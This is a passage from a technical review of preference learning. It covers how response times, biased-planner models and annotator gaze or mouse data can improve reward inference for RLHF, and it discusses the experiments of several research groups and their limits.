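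The model also seems not to have described the response times very well. The researchers predicted an average time for each choice and drew an interval of one standard deviation on either side. About 95% of the actual times fell inside, which they treat as a success, but under the drift-diffusion model only about 80% should. The real times varied less than the model predicts. A fairly constant time for reading the options and pressing a key would have this effect, since it lengthens every response without adding much variation.

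### Anonymous people with different preferences

RLHF datasets usually pool judgments from many people, often without recording who made each one. Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer answer A with a drift of 1, the other 40% prefer B with a drift of 3, and all have a boundary of 1. The average drift is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so on average they prefer B. But 53% of the choices go to A, because people with strong preferences get one vote each, like everyone else. A Bradley–Terry model therefore gives A the higher reward, however much data it is fitted to.

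Dividing the mean choice by the mean time does not help. Mean time is always positive, so the result, about 0.1 in favor of A, always favors the majority choice. A program has to use the time of each individual choice, as Echenique and colleagues did in 2026. Their estimator assigns a positive number to a choice of A and a negative number to a choice of B, with a size that depends on how long the choice took. If the boundary is 1, the size is 4 for a choice after 0.2 units of time, 1 after 0.5 units, and about 0.16 after 1 unit. After 2 units, it is close to 0.

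The researchers derived these weights so that a person's weighted choices average to exactly that person's drift, whatever its value. They prove that no other smooth weighting has this property. In the example, averaging over the whole group then gives −0.6, even if each annotator makes only one choice and is anonymous.

Calculating the weights requires the boundary, which the program estimates from the fastest responses. Even people with strong preferences need some time to collect enough evidence to reach it, so the rarer very fast responses are, the higher the boundary must be.

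In simulations where everyone had the same boundary, the Bradley–Terry model's error stopped falling as the data grew, while the new estimator's error kept falling. Echenique and colleagues cite a theorem by Gölz and colleagues about the worst case for any method that uses only choices and so ignores preference strength. With a β of 2, which corresponds to a boundary of 1, the best option can be worth at least 1.3 times as much to people on average as the option the method selects, and with a β of 10, at least 5 times as much. If everyone follows the drift-diffusion model with the same boundary, using response times removes this gap given enough data.

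#### The test on real choices

Echenique and colleagues also returned to the choices between money today and $10 later, this time hiding which of the 98 people had made each of the 13,793 choices. They estimated the average weights on money and delay and compared them with a target by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights are in exactly the same proportion. With a sample of 5,000 choices, the estimator that used response times reached about 0.998, which is about 4 degrees from the target. The Bradley–Terry model leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994, or about 6 to 7 degrees from the target.

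The improvement is real but small, and the task had only two features. The target is also open to question, because the researchers built it by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and averaging the results. This fit measures the product of drift and boundary, so careful people influence the target more than impulsive people with equally strong preferences. The experiment is therefore evidence that anonymous response times can partly make up for not knowing who made each choice, but it cannot confirm that the estimate is close to people's average drift.

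#### When people differ in caution

The method works poorly when boundaries differ, because it applies the lowest one in the group to everyone. In the earlier comparison of preference strength and caution, one person had a drift and boundary of 1, and the other had a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2. If the program uses a boundary of 1 for both, it estimates the first person's drift correctly. But the second person takes much longer to decide, and slow choices add almost nothing to the estimate. The program would put that person's drift at about 0.06 instead of 0.5, so the preferences of careful annotators would have almost no effect on the average.

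Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each known group, such as each type of task or annotation interface. This helps only if people within a group are about equally careful.

Careless clicks cause the opposite problem. Suppose annotators take 20 seconds on average to decide between two equally good answers, and someone clicks on A after one second without reading. With a boundary of 1, one second is 0.05 units of time, and that click counts as 19. If 1% of judgments were clicks like this, all on A, they would move the average by about 0.19 toward A. Shuffling the answers' positions would cancel most of these errors but leave a lot of noise. The clicks would also lower the estimated boundary, which depends on the fastest responses. A developer would have to discard implausibly fast judgments before using the method, and the result could depend heavily on the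 cutoff they chose.

Reading time is a further difficulty. The researchers extend their method to a non-decision time that is the same for every judgment, but leave varying times to future work. For long answers, they suggest adding a feature to the reward model for how hard the answers are to compare. This may not be an adequate substitute, because such a feature changes the drift and so makes one answer more likely to be chosen, while reading time delays the decision whichever answer is chosen.

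#### Whether drifts can be averaged

Averaging drifts across people treats them as measures of preference strength on a common scale. Echenique and colleagues present this as a way around Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule based only on people's rankings can meet a few basic requirements. The theorem does not apply if one can compare how strongly different people feel.

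However, because drift measures value relative to noise, an expert judging proofs would influence the average more than a novice who cares just as much about correctness. This may be desirable for proofs. For a question of taste or politics, averaging would give more influence to people who find the question easy, even if they have no more at stake. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to compare the preferences of groups in surveys. Its method also estimates response biases, so researchers could adjust for a tendency to agree quickly with any statement. This adjustment would not settle whether equal drifts deserve equal weight, which is partly a moral question.

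#### Adapting to one person

A program could learn each person's reward separately instead of averaging across people. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) studies a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, that reads a few of a new person's choices and predicts the next one without further training. The paper proves that it can remain wrong about some people even after seeing unlimited choices. The network in the proof averages the choices and then applies a fixed linear formula, but the relationship between rewards and average choices is curved. Dividing mean choice by mean decision time makes the relationship linear, so even this simple network can adapt correctly when it has response times.

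Sun and colleagues describe adapting to a new person from choices alone as fundamentally impossible, but their proof covers only a restricted kind of single-layer network. Under their assumptions, logistic regression on the same unlimited set of choices would recover the new person's rewards. A more flexible network might learn to do the same, and response times would then mainly reduce the number of choices it needs.

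## Experiments with models of how demonstrators plan

A person who demonstrates a task has to plan, because they make a series of decisions and each affects which options come next, whereas an annotator who picks one of two answers makes only one decision. Suppose someone takes a slow road to the airport. They may enjoy the view, but they may also have failed to think of the motorway, believed wrongly that it was closed, or taken the slow road to get a coffee they had meant to skip. A noisy-rational model can explain the choice only by a high reward or by random error.

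The alternative explanations concern what Armstrong and Mindermann call the planner, which turns a reward into actions. Several research groups have replaced the noisy-rational planner with one that discounts the future, misjudges risks or stops searching early. Unlike the drift-diffusion model, these planners don't predict how long a decision takes. But they can describe a mistake that affects a whole sequence of actions.

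### Liking or temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, looked for a way to distinguish liking something from being tempted by it. They used hyperbolic discounting, the formula that Kvam and colleagues fitted to delayed payments, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + k·d. With k = 1 and one step per day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. But the same person prefers $110 in 31 days, which counts as $3.44, to $100 in 30 days, which counts as $3.23, and then switches to the $100 on the 30th day, when it is available immediately.

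The main example is a walk to lunch. To put numbers on it, suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to someone and a donut is worth 6. The café is 7 steps away. One donut shop is 5 steps away, on the route to the café, and another branch is 4 steps away in a different direction. With k = 1, the options look like this at the start:

café: 10 / (1 + 7) = 1.25

nearer donut shop: 6 / (1 + 4) = 1.2

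donut shop on the route: 6 / (1 + 5) = 1

The person sets off for the café. When they are one step from the donut shop and three steps from the café, they value the donut at 6/2 = 3 and the café at 10/4 = 2.5, so they go into the donut shop.

A noisy-rational learner that sees where the person ate infers that they like donuts more. It has to treat the route as an error, because someone who wanted a donut would have gone to the nearer branch. Hyperbolic discounting explains both the route and the meal, and it also narrows down the values. If a donut is worth 6, the café must be worth more than 9.6 to attract the person at the start and less than 12 for them to choose the donut at the door. With k = 0.5, the range is 9 to 10. The program isn't given k in advance, but the café is worth more than the donut in both cases.

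This person doesn't foresee their own change of mind, so Evans and colleagues call them naive. A sophisticated person foresees it and may take a longer route that avoids the donut shop. The program allows for both types, along with false beliefs and random error, and infers them together with the rewards. In one test, the data were three lunches, two at the donut shop and one at the café. The program inferred a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts.

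The walker was a figure on a map, with no true reward to check this against, so Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the walker's preferences. Of 50 people who saw the three lunches, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, which is too close to an even split to support either reading. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations of a single walk after seeing two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. They rated temptation highest. People who had not seen the earlier trips more often wrote that the walker didn't know about the nearer branch or preferred the other one. The program also ranked those explanations above temptation without the earlier trips. A single walk is therefore poor evidence of temptation, and a program would need data on the same person's choices when no donut shop was in the way.

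### Mistakes that reveal more than good decisions

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated demonstrators so they could compare each inferred reward with the true one. They point out that experimenters can't assign a bias to a real person or observe the person's reward function. Asking people what they want would not solve the problem, since their answers might be biased too.

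The simulations start from the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. Each bias changes one part of the equation. For example, inflating the probability of good outcomes produces optimism, and looking only a few steps ahead produces myopia. Choosing actions with some randomness, instead of always taking the best one, gives the noisy-rational model.

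In the first experiment, the program was given the demonstrator's exact bias and had to identify the true reward among 64 possibilities in small random worlds. After 30 actions, seven of the eight biases had at least one setting that led to better inferences than optimal behavior did. Strong optimism led to the best inferences. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

Biased behavior can be more informative than optimal behavior because it sometimes varies more with the reward. In a grid from the paper, a large reward worth 4 lies beyond a hole and a smaller one lies nearby. An optimal demonstrator makes the detour to the large reward whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing, so nobody can tell which from the route. A demonstrator who looks only five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward if it is worth anything. Random error can help for a similar reason.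 If A is worth more than B, an optimal person always chooses A, so their choices don't show how large the difference is. With β = 1, a noisy person would choose B 27% of the time if the difference were 1 and almost never if it were 9.

Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation, where a car merged into traffic under one of four possible rewards. The demonstrator planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. The table shows their scores for Bayesian inference, converted to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the program gave to the true reward. The other two columns come from a second method that produces a single estimate of the reward.

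| Steps planned ahead | Probability given to the true reward | Similarity of estimated and true rewards | Normalized return from acting on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 25% | 0.35 | 0.86 |

Random guessing among four rewards would give 25%, so the program learned almost nothing from the demonstrator who planned furthest ahead. That driver merged much the same way under every reward. The more myopic drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. The returns differ much less than the similarities do, so a poor estimate of the reward still led to fairly good driving in this situation.

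All these gains require a correct model of the bias. When the program instead modeled every demonstrator as noisily rational, its inferences were much worse, and sometimes worse than if it had ignored the demonstrations. In the grid, if a myopic person took the nearby reward, the program would infer that the distant one was worth little more. The program used a fixed β of 10, and Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that fitting β would have reduced these errors.

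In many cases, the program did better than it did under this assumption even when its model had the right type of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when its model swapped two kinds of myopia, a short horizon and heavy discounting. But the program needed a precise model to get more information from a biased person than from an optimal one. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task, so that the bias would be known in advance, but they did not try this with real people.

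### Learning the planner from data

A program could also try to learn the demonstrator's biases instead of assuming them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, illustrate the appeal of this approach with an example. A student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student probably underestimated how long the work would take. A program that assumed hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

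The researchers trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting the demonstrator's actions from a map and a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that behavior alone cannot separate the planner from the reward, so the researchers tried two methods that used more than behavior. In the first, they trained the planner on 7,000 maps with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards on 1,000 others. The second used no known rewards. The researchers started with a network that had learned to plan optimally, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations.

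There were 12 simulated demonstrators. One was optimal, five had biases such as myopia or overconfidence, and the other six were noisy copies of these. To score an inferred reward, the researchers planned optimally for it and measured how much true reward this earned, as a percentage of the maximum. Averaging their published results gives:

| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
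|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the planner, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning algorithm that assumes near-optimal behavior | 96% | 48% |

Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network that plans only approximately far outweighs the benefit of learning biases. This is true of the demonstrators without noise. Five of those six had a bias that the exact algorithm did not model, and it still scored about 9 percentage points higher than the learned planners. With noisy demonstrators, the learned planners did much better, because the exact algorithm could not account well for random errors. Over all 12 demonstrators, the exact algorithm averaged 72%, compared with 86% and 90% for the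 learned planners.

In these experiments, ignoring random error did more harm than ignoring bias. The task may partly explain this result. Shah and colleagues suspect that even a biased demonstrator often reached the most valuable square, and a program that can identify that square can earn most of the reward. Biases mattered more when demonstrators were also noisy. For noisy hyperbolic discounters, the version that learned the planner from known rewards scored almost 99%, while the network that assumed noisy rationality scored about 76%.

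This study also measured both prediction and recovered values, and the method that predicted behavior best recovered nearly useless rewards. The researchers moved the walls on each map, kept the rewards the same and tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's new actions. The best predictor, a network that learned planner and reward together without starting from an optimal planner, predicted 72% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, but planning for its inferred rewards earned less than 3% of the maximum. The exact algorithm predicted only 26% of the actions, but planning for its rewards earned 98%. Prediction scores are hard to interpret here because several actions are often equally good. Even so, the network had learned a planner and a reward that were each wrong but together predicted most of the behavior, much like the reversed pairs in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

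### Which options the demonstrator considered

People cannot choose an option they never thought of. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack next to it. A program that assumes the shopper compared the two packs infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

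Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrators in grids with lava and a goal. When they randomly varied which routes the demonstrator and the program considered, the program's mistake usually did not change the route it then took. The errors were largest when the demonstrator had missed the best route and each side also considered routes that the other did not. In the most extreme case, the demonstrator chose the worst route on the program's list, and the program's estimate of the reward moved toward the opposite of the true one.

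One simulated demonstrator had a plausible bias of this kind. They considered only routes that ended at the goal, since "goal" suggests the end of a task. The program treated the goal as one feature among several. The best route avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so the demonstrator didn't think of it and walked through lava instead. The program interpreted this choice as if the demonstrator had considered the best route and rejected it, and the reward it inferred led it to act badly.

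A model of search can explain why someone misses an option. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, describe an agent that explores a limited number of future situations, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and plans again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The limit varies at random from one round of planning to the next. The search itself is also noisy. The probability of exploring a situation s next is proportional to

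exp(−[cost so far + estimated distance from s to the goal] / γ)

where a higher γ makes the search more random.

In one puzzle, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door to get closer to the gem, not realizing that it should have collected two other keys first, and gets stuck. An observer who assumes that agents pursue only goals they can reach would rule out the blue gem, even though that is what the agent wants.

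The noisy-rational model handles such cases poorly because it treats every action as a separate chance to make a mistake. Suppose a bad plan leads to four wrong moves in a row. If each wrong move has a 10% probability, the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the program will probably infer the wrong goal. If people instead form a bad plan 10% of the time and then follow it, the same four moves have a probability of 10%.

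To infer the goal, the program keeps many hypotheses, each consisting of a possible goal and a partial plan for reaching it. As the agent acts, the program extends these plans and gives more weight to those that match the agent's actions. It doesn't have to work out the best plan for every goal in advance, which would be far too slow in large puzzles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that the program identified goals more accurately than a standard form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, including from plans that failed. But identifying a goal is easier than recovering a full reward. A robot can't infer how much time or risk the blue gem is worth to someone just from the fact that they want it.

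#### Similar routes

Even when the program lists the right routes, it needs a rule for counting those that are nearly the same. A noisy-rational model treats each as a separate option, as in the example of the red and blue buses. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested whether people choose as this model predicts. They showed 80 people recruited online a grid with an obstacle in the middle. Some saw one good route to the left of the obstacle and one to the right, and 47.5% of them chose the left. Others saw one good route on the left and three similar ones on the right. Under the noisy-rational model, the left route's share would have fallen to 23%, but it was 41%.

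The 37 people in the second group are enough to reject the noisy-rational prediction, though not by a wide margin. Each route on the right got about 20% of their choices on average, so a learner that assumed noisy rationality would wrongly estimate the left route's reward to be about 0.7 higher than that of a route on the right. In the first group, the left route was slightly less popular than the right one.

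Bobu and colleagues' alternative divides the weight of each route by a measure of how many similar routes there are:

P(route) is proportional to exp(reward of route) / (total similarity to all routes)

If the three routes on the right count as full duplicates, each gets a third of its usual weight and the left route's predicted share stays at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which is statistically compatible with this prediction.

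Continuous spaces, such as the possible movements of a robot arm, always contain many similar paths. A noisy-rational learner draws weak conclusions from a path that resembles many others and strong ones from an unusual path, even if the demonstrator had no special reason for choosing either. Bobu and colleagues tested how this affects inferred rewards, using 1,200 sets of simulated demonstrations from each of the two models. Whichever model had generated the data, the program found the true reward more often when it assumed that model. The similarity model therefore improves inference only to the extent that people behave as it predicts, and the evidence that they do comes from one small grid.

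The researchers then had 12 people guide a robot arm by hand while it carried a mug of coffee. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. The program can't consider every possible path, so it draws a random sample, and different samples can lead to different inferred rewards. Since nobody knew the participants' exact rewards, the researchers measured how consistent the inferred rewards were across samples. In the laptop task, the similarity model was more consistent than the noisy-rational model with samples of up to 100 paths, and the two were about equally consistent with larger samples. When the program pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, however, the noisy-rational model was more consistent at the smallest sample sizes.

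Consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, since a program that ignored the demonstrations would give the same answer every time. Bobu and colleagues say they don't know which model was more accurate on the pooled data. Hong and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiment is still the closest evidence for human behavior with a known objective.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

All the demonstrators so far had fixed preferences and a fixed way of planning. But someone new to a streaming service may watch romances, comedies and documentaries before discovering that they like thrillers best. A program that assumed every early choice reflected a settled preference would draw the wrong conclusion about what they want.

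*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) analyzes this problem mathematically, without experiments. It considers no-regret learners, among others. A no-regret learner's average shortfall from always making the best choice shrinks toward zero. A program that watches such a learner can do well by copying the learner's latest choice. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and the learner's total shortfall after T choices is at most f(T), the program's is at most 1 + f(T).

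The program can't learn much more than which choice is best. Suppose a person watches a thriller every night from the start. They have no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and every other genre is worth 0, but they also have none if all genres are worth the same. The program can't distinguish these cases, however many nights it observes. This is a problem if thrillers become unavailable, because the program can't infer whether a documentary would do just as well.

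The paper gets a better result for people who choose noisily according to their current estimates of the rewards, provided those estimates approach the true rewards quickly enough. The program counts how often the person has made each choice and converts the frequencies into rewards with the usual logarithm. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies and β is 1. A viewer who doesn't know this at first chooses each genre half the time for 100 evenings, then discovers the difference and chooses thrillers 73% of the time. If the viewer's choices match these percentages, the program would estimate a difference of 0.47 after 200 evenings and 0.89 after 1,000. The error from the early choices shrinks slowly.

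As in Chan and colleagues' experiments, noise reveals the size of a preference. The guarantee also requires that the program know β and that the viewer's errors follow the noisy-rational formula, applied to their current beliefs. The paper notes that this formula doesn't represent the limits of human reasoning well, since a person would need perfect estimates of the rewards to follow it exactly. It leaves learners with more realistic limits to future work.

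### Process models that choose actions

Researchers have also used decision field theory in work on demonstrations, but mainly to choose actions. Glazier and colleagues start with an agent that knows the ordinary reward for a task, such as 10 points for reaching a goal and a small deduction for each move. The agent then watches demonstrations in a world with hidden penalties for certain squares, colors and moves. It uses maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning to find the penalties that best explain why the demonstrators don't simply maximize the ordinary reward. The researchers simulated the demonstrations and compared the inferred penalties with the true ones. As the number of demonstrations grew, the agent less often missed real penalties or inferred ones that didn't exist.

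The agent uses decision field theory only after this step, to combine a policy that ignores the penalties with one that respects them. At each move, an action's two attributes are its probabilities under the two policies, and the agent's attention shifts between them. In 100 random worlds, this agent reached the goal by shorter paths and broke fewer constraints than one that used a weighted average of the two policies.

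Decision field theory can also produce choices that averaging cannot. Suppose one policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the other gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. No weighted average makes the middle action the most likely, but the theory can, through the compromise effect. But if compromise and attraction effects are errors, as the rectangle experiments suggest, an agent that reproduces them will sometimes switch between two good actions because of an irrelevant third.

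Glazier and colleagues call the resulting trade-offs human-like, but they had no human behavior to compare them with, because their demonstrations came from an optimal policy. In a follow-up, *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022), Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues judged how human-like an agent's paths were by their similarity to paths generated with decision field theory. The agent also used decision field theory for its slower decisions, so some similarity was built in.

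### Language models as demonstrators

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) used language models as the demonstrators and fitted their values and planning limits together. The models played three games in which private gain conflicted with the good of a group or its environment. The fitted values cover the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The planning parameters include a discount factor, the probability of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a rate of random lapses.

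Leaving out the planning limits could make a short-sighted player look selfish. Suppose taking extra fish from a shared lake gains a player 3 now but loses the same player 5 in the next round. Even a player who cares only about their own payoff should leave the fish alone. A player with a discount factor below 0.6 will take them, because the future loss then counts for less than 3. A program that assumed perfect planning would have to attribute the overfishing to the player's values, such as a desire to harm the environment.

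Models fitted with both sets of parameters predicted new choices better than models that assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game helped predict play in the others. Preferences measured with standard questionnaires and simple choice tasks did not consistently predict play.

Abels and colleagues could also partly check the recovered values. They instructed the language models to play 24 characters with different priorities, such as concern for the environment, and the inferred preferences broadly matched the instructions. The mismatches on particular values, models and games are hard to interpret, because the inference may have been wrong or the language model may not have acted on the priorities it was given.

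## Response times and gaze of annotators who compare AI outputs

Most evidence on response times comes from people choosing between snacks, gambles or sums of money, which takes a few seconds. Annotators have to read two answers before choosing, so their exact times are harder to interpret. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore designed ResponseRank, a method that uses only the order of response times, and tested it on real comparisons of chatbot answers.

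### Ranking comparisons by speed

ResponseRank first divides the comparisons into strata, groups in which a faster response should indicate a stronger preference. The simplest version has one stratum per annotator, so it never compares a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. Each comparison's score is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one. Within each stratum, ResponseRank orders the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds a last entry, the anchor, with a fixed score of 0. Training then makes the observed rankings as probable as possible under the Plackett–Luce model, which applies the noisy-rational formula repeatedly, first to choose the top entry from the whole list and then to choose each next entry from those that remain.

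Suppose a stratum contains a fast comparison with score s₁ and a slow one with score s₂. The probability of the observed ranking is

P = exp(s₁) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1] × exp(s₂) / [exp(s₂) + 1]

where the 1 is exp(0), for the anchor. If the reward model currently scores the fast comparison 2 and the slow one 1, this probability is 0.49. If the scores are the other way round, it is 0.22. A Bradley–Terry model gives the two choices a joint probability of 0.64 in both cases, because it ignores which was faster. ResponseRank therefore favors a larger reward difference for the faster comparison, while the anchor favors positive scores, so that the chosen answer has the higher reward. With one comparison in a stratum, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry, so developers can mix in judgments that have no recorded time.

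The method requires only that, within a stratum, stronger preferences tend to come with faster responses. Doubling all of one annotator's times, or adding 20 seconds to each, does not change how that annotator's responses rank by speed. But a careless click after one second goes to the top of the ranking, so the reward model learns it as one of that annotator's strongest preferences.

Kaufmann and colleagues first simulated choices and response times for 50 training comparisons, divided among five annotators who worked at different speeds. ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match the accuracy that Bradley–Terry reached with all of them. It helped least when the drift-diffusion model generated the data, because those times were the noisiest. It raised accuracy from 76.3% to 77.7% on that data, and from 76.9% to 80.8% when the times followed a simpler, less noisy rule. The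 simulated times did not include time spent reading.

The reward model was less accurate with a bad ranking than with no ranking. Accuracy fell to 69.9% when the researchers ranked all five annotators' drift-diffusion times together, and to 67.2% when they shuffled the times at random. The model is trained to fit whatever order it is given, so response times are worth using only if they are fairly informative.

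### Real times in MultiPref

The real comparisons came from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers judged pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Four people judged each pair, but the researchers trained on one randomly chosen judgment per pair to imitate ordinary RLHF data. They ranked response times two at a time, because small rankings had proved less sensitive to noise, and only compared times from the same annotator for texts of similar length. They then replaced response times with other signals of preference strength. The table gives average scores over 30 training runs on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models that uses prompts from outside MultiPref.

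| Training signal | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
| Choices alone (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Choices ranked by response time | 47.2 |
| Choices ranked at random | 47.7 |
| Choices ranked by stated strength | 53.2 |
| Choices ranked by agreement among annotators | 55.6 |

Real response times lowered the score by about as much as random numbers did. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, real response times gave higher accuracy than Bradley–Terry (72.4% against 70.9%), but random rankings gave 72.2%, and Bradley–Terry reached 74.2% when the researchers stopped training it one pass earlier. The small gain therefore probably came from less overfitting rather than from the response times themselves.

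ResponseRank raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points when it used agreement among the four annotators, so the method can work on real data with a good signal. The ranking seems to matter as well as the extra judgments, because a Bradley–Terry model that used the same agreement scores as target probabilities gained only 0.5 points, which could easily be chance. ResponseRank with agreement also matched the final Bradley–Terry score using about 30% fewer pairs.

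That saving is in the number of pairs, but each agreement score requires four judgments. ResponseRank scored between 37.7 and 41.2 with agreement scores for 20% to 30% of the pairs. Bradley–Terry scored 52.6 with one judgment for every pair, roughly the same total. The comparison is not quite fair because smaller training sets also meant fewer training steps, but a developer with a fixed budget would probably do better to collect new pairs than to have four people judge each pair.

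Annotators marked the strength of each preference as slight or clear. The gain from using stated strength was 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. A third of the comparisons could not be paired with one that had the other label, so they contributed only their choice. The labels do seem informative, though. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat some comparisons after three days, and found the "slightly better" judgments so inconsistent that it used only the "much better" ones to test its models.

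### Why the times revealed so little

Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that MultiPref's timer ran too long, because the recorded time also includes the time annotators spent rating the strength of each preference, comparing the answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and justifying their judgments. Someone who decides in five seconds and then spends a minute explaining why would appear to have a weak preference. This explanation is plausible, but nobody can check it with MultiPref's data, which includes only the total time.

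Reading clearly took up a large part of the response time. For a typical annotator, response time had a correlation of 0.47 with the length of the texts and only −0.08 with agreement, which the researchers used as a stand-in for preference strength. With a correlation that weak, the faster of two comparisons by the same person has the higher agreement roughly 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

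Among texts of similar length, the correlation between response time and agreement shrank to −0.05. If differences in reading time had been hiding a strong correlation, this comparison should have revealed it. People agreed slightly less about longer texts, so length explained part of the original weak correlation. Annotators may also have skimmed long answers, which would make length a poor measure of reading time.

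Another possible explanation is that some annotators were more careful than others. When the researchers ranked everyone's times together, the reward model did worse on held-out comparisons than it did with random rankings, perhaps because the fastest annotators were careless and the method treated their judgments as strong preferences. Ranking within annotators removes such differences between people, but it brought no improvement on RewardBench 2, and it can't correct for someone who grows careless over a session. Breaks are a less likely explanation. An hour's break can only move a comparison to the bottom of its ranking, so breaks would have to be very common to disrupt the order much.

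The dataset was also small for this purpose. Without ties and the comparisons held back for testing, the training data contained about 25 judgments per annotator, or about three in each of the eight length groups. Agreement between annotators is also an imperfect measure of preference strength, since an annotator can feel strongly about a pair that divides everyone else. The weak correlations therefore don't rule out that response times reflected each annotator's own preference strength, although any such signal didn't help the reward model.

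### What a clean test would record

A better test would time annotators from when both answers appear until they pick one, and ask every other question afterwards. To estimate reading time, the interface could show the answers one at a time and have the annotator press a key to move on. This would only partly separate reading from deciding, because people begin to form a preference while they read. The interface should also log when an annotator switches to another window or stops scrolling, so that the researchers can exclude breaks by a rule they set in advance.

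Each record must include an annotator code, the comparison's position in the session, the length of both answers and which answer was on the left. Every annotator should judge enough pairs to fill several strata. The test also requires a measure of preference strength that does not depend on response time. One option is to have the same people judge some pairs repeatedly, days apart, and count how often they choose the same answer.

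MultiPref showed that random rankings are a necessary control. Ranking by text length would be a useful second control. If it worked as well as ranking by response time, the response times would have added nothing beyond word counts.

### Gaze during a choice

In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) used a similar protocol, but with images. They showed 30 people a text prompt with two AI-generated images side by side and recorded their gaze. Each person made 60 choices by pressing a key and rated their confidence only afterward, so the response time, which averaged 11 seconds, covered only looking and choosing.

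Response time distinguished high-confidence choices from the rest with 58% accuracy, compared with 55% for always guessing the more common category. Accuracy understates how informative the times were, because a classifier that used only response time could rank a random pair of one confident and one less confident choice correctly 66% of the time. The corresponding figure for MultiPref was about 53%, but it concerned agreement rather than confidence, so the comparison is only suggestive. Such a difference would be expected if MultiPref's long texts and extra questions had obscured the signal.

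The number of times people looked from one image to the other predicted their confidence better, with an accuracy of 66%. When people were unsure, they took longer and so had more time to switch, but they also switched more often per second (0.38 times, compared with 0.31 when they were confident). Still, the researchers measured confidence by asking people, which is much cheaper than using an eye tracker. Gaze would be more valuable if it revealed unreliable judgments that people were confident about, but the experiment didn't test this because it compared gaze only with people's own confidence ratings.

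The last image people looked at also predicted which one they chose, with 76% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. Without the last look, measures from the whole trial, such as viewing time, were 68% accurate. These predictions are no use to a reward model that already has the annotator's choice, so they could help only with people who never state one.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found that annotators split their gaze evenly between the images until about one second before the key press. Their gaze then moved toward the image they chose, which had about 80% of it by the end. The attentional drift-diffusion model predicts a shift like this, and so does Zylberberg and colleagues' proposal that people look at what they have already chosen. Papadopoulos and colleagues fitted curves to the shift but did not fit a model of the decision, so their results cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

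Studies of text have looked at reading more often than at choosing. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used a laboratory eye tracker to record 24 people as they read two chatbot answers one after the other, rated each and then picked one. People read the answers they preferred differently from those they rejected. But the two answers were never on screen together, so the recordings cannot show the shifts of attention between options that the attentional model describes.

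### Mouse movements and webcams

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) studied 59 crowdworkers outside the laboratory as they questioned chatbots about topics of their choice. A website tracked each worker's mouse and estimated their gaze from their own webcam. In 695 of the sessions, workers compared answers from two chatbots side by side. Reward models given only the text predicted the workers' preferences with about 55% accuracy. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% with features such as how far down each answer workers had read and for how long.

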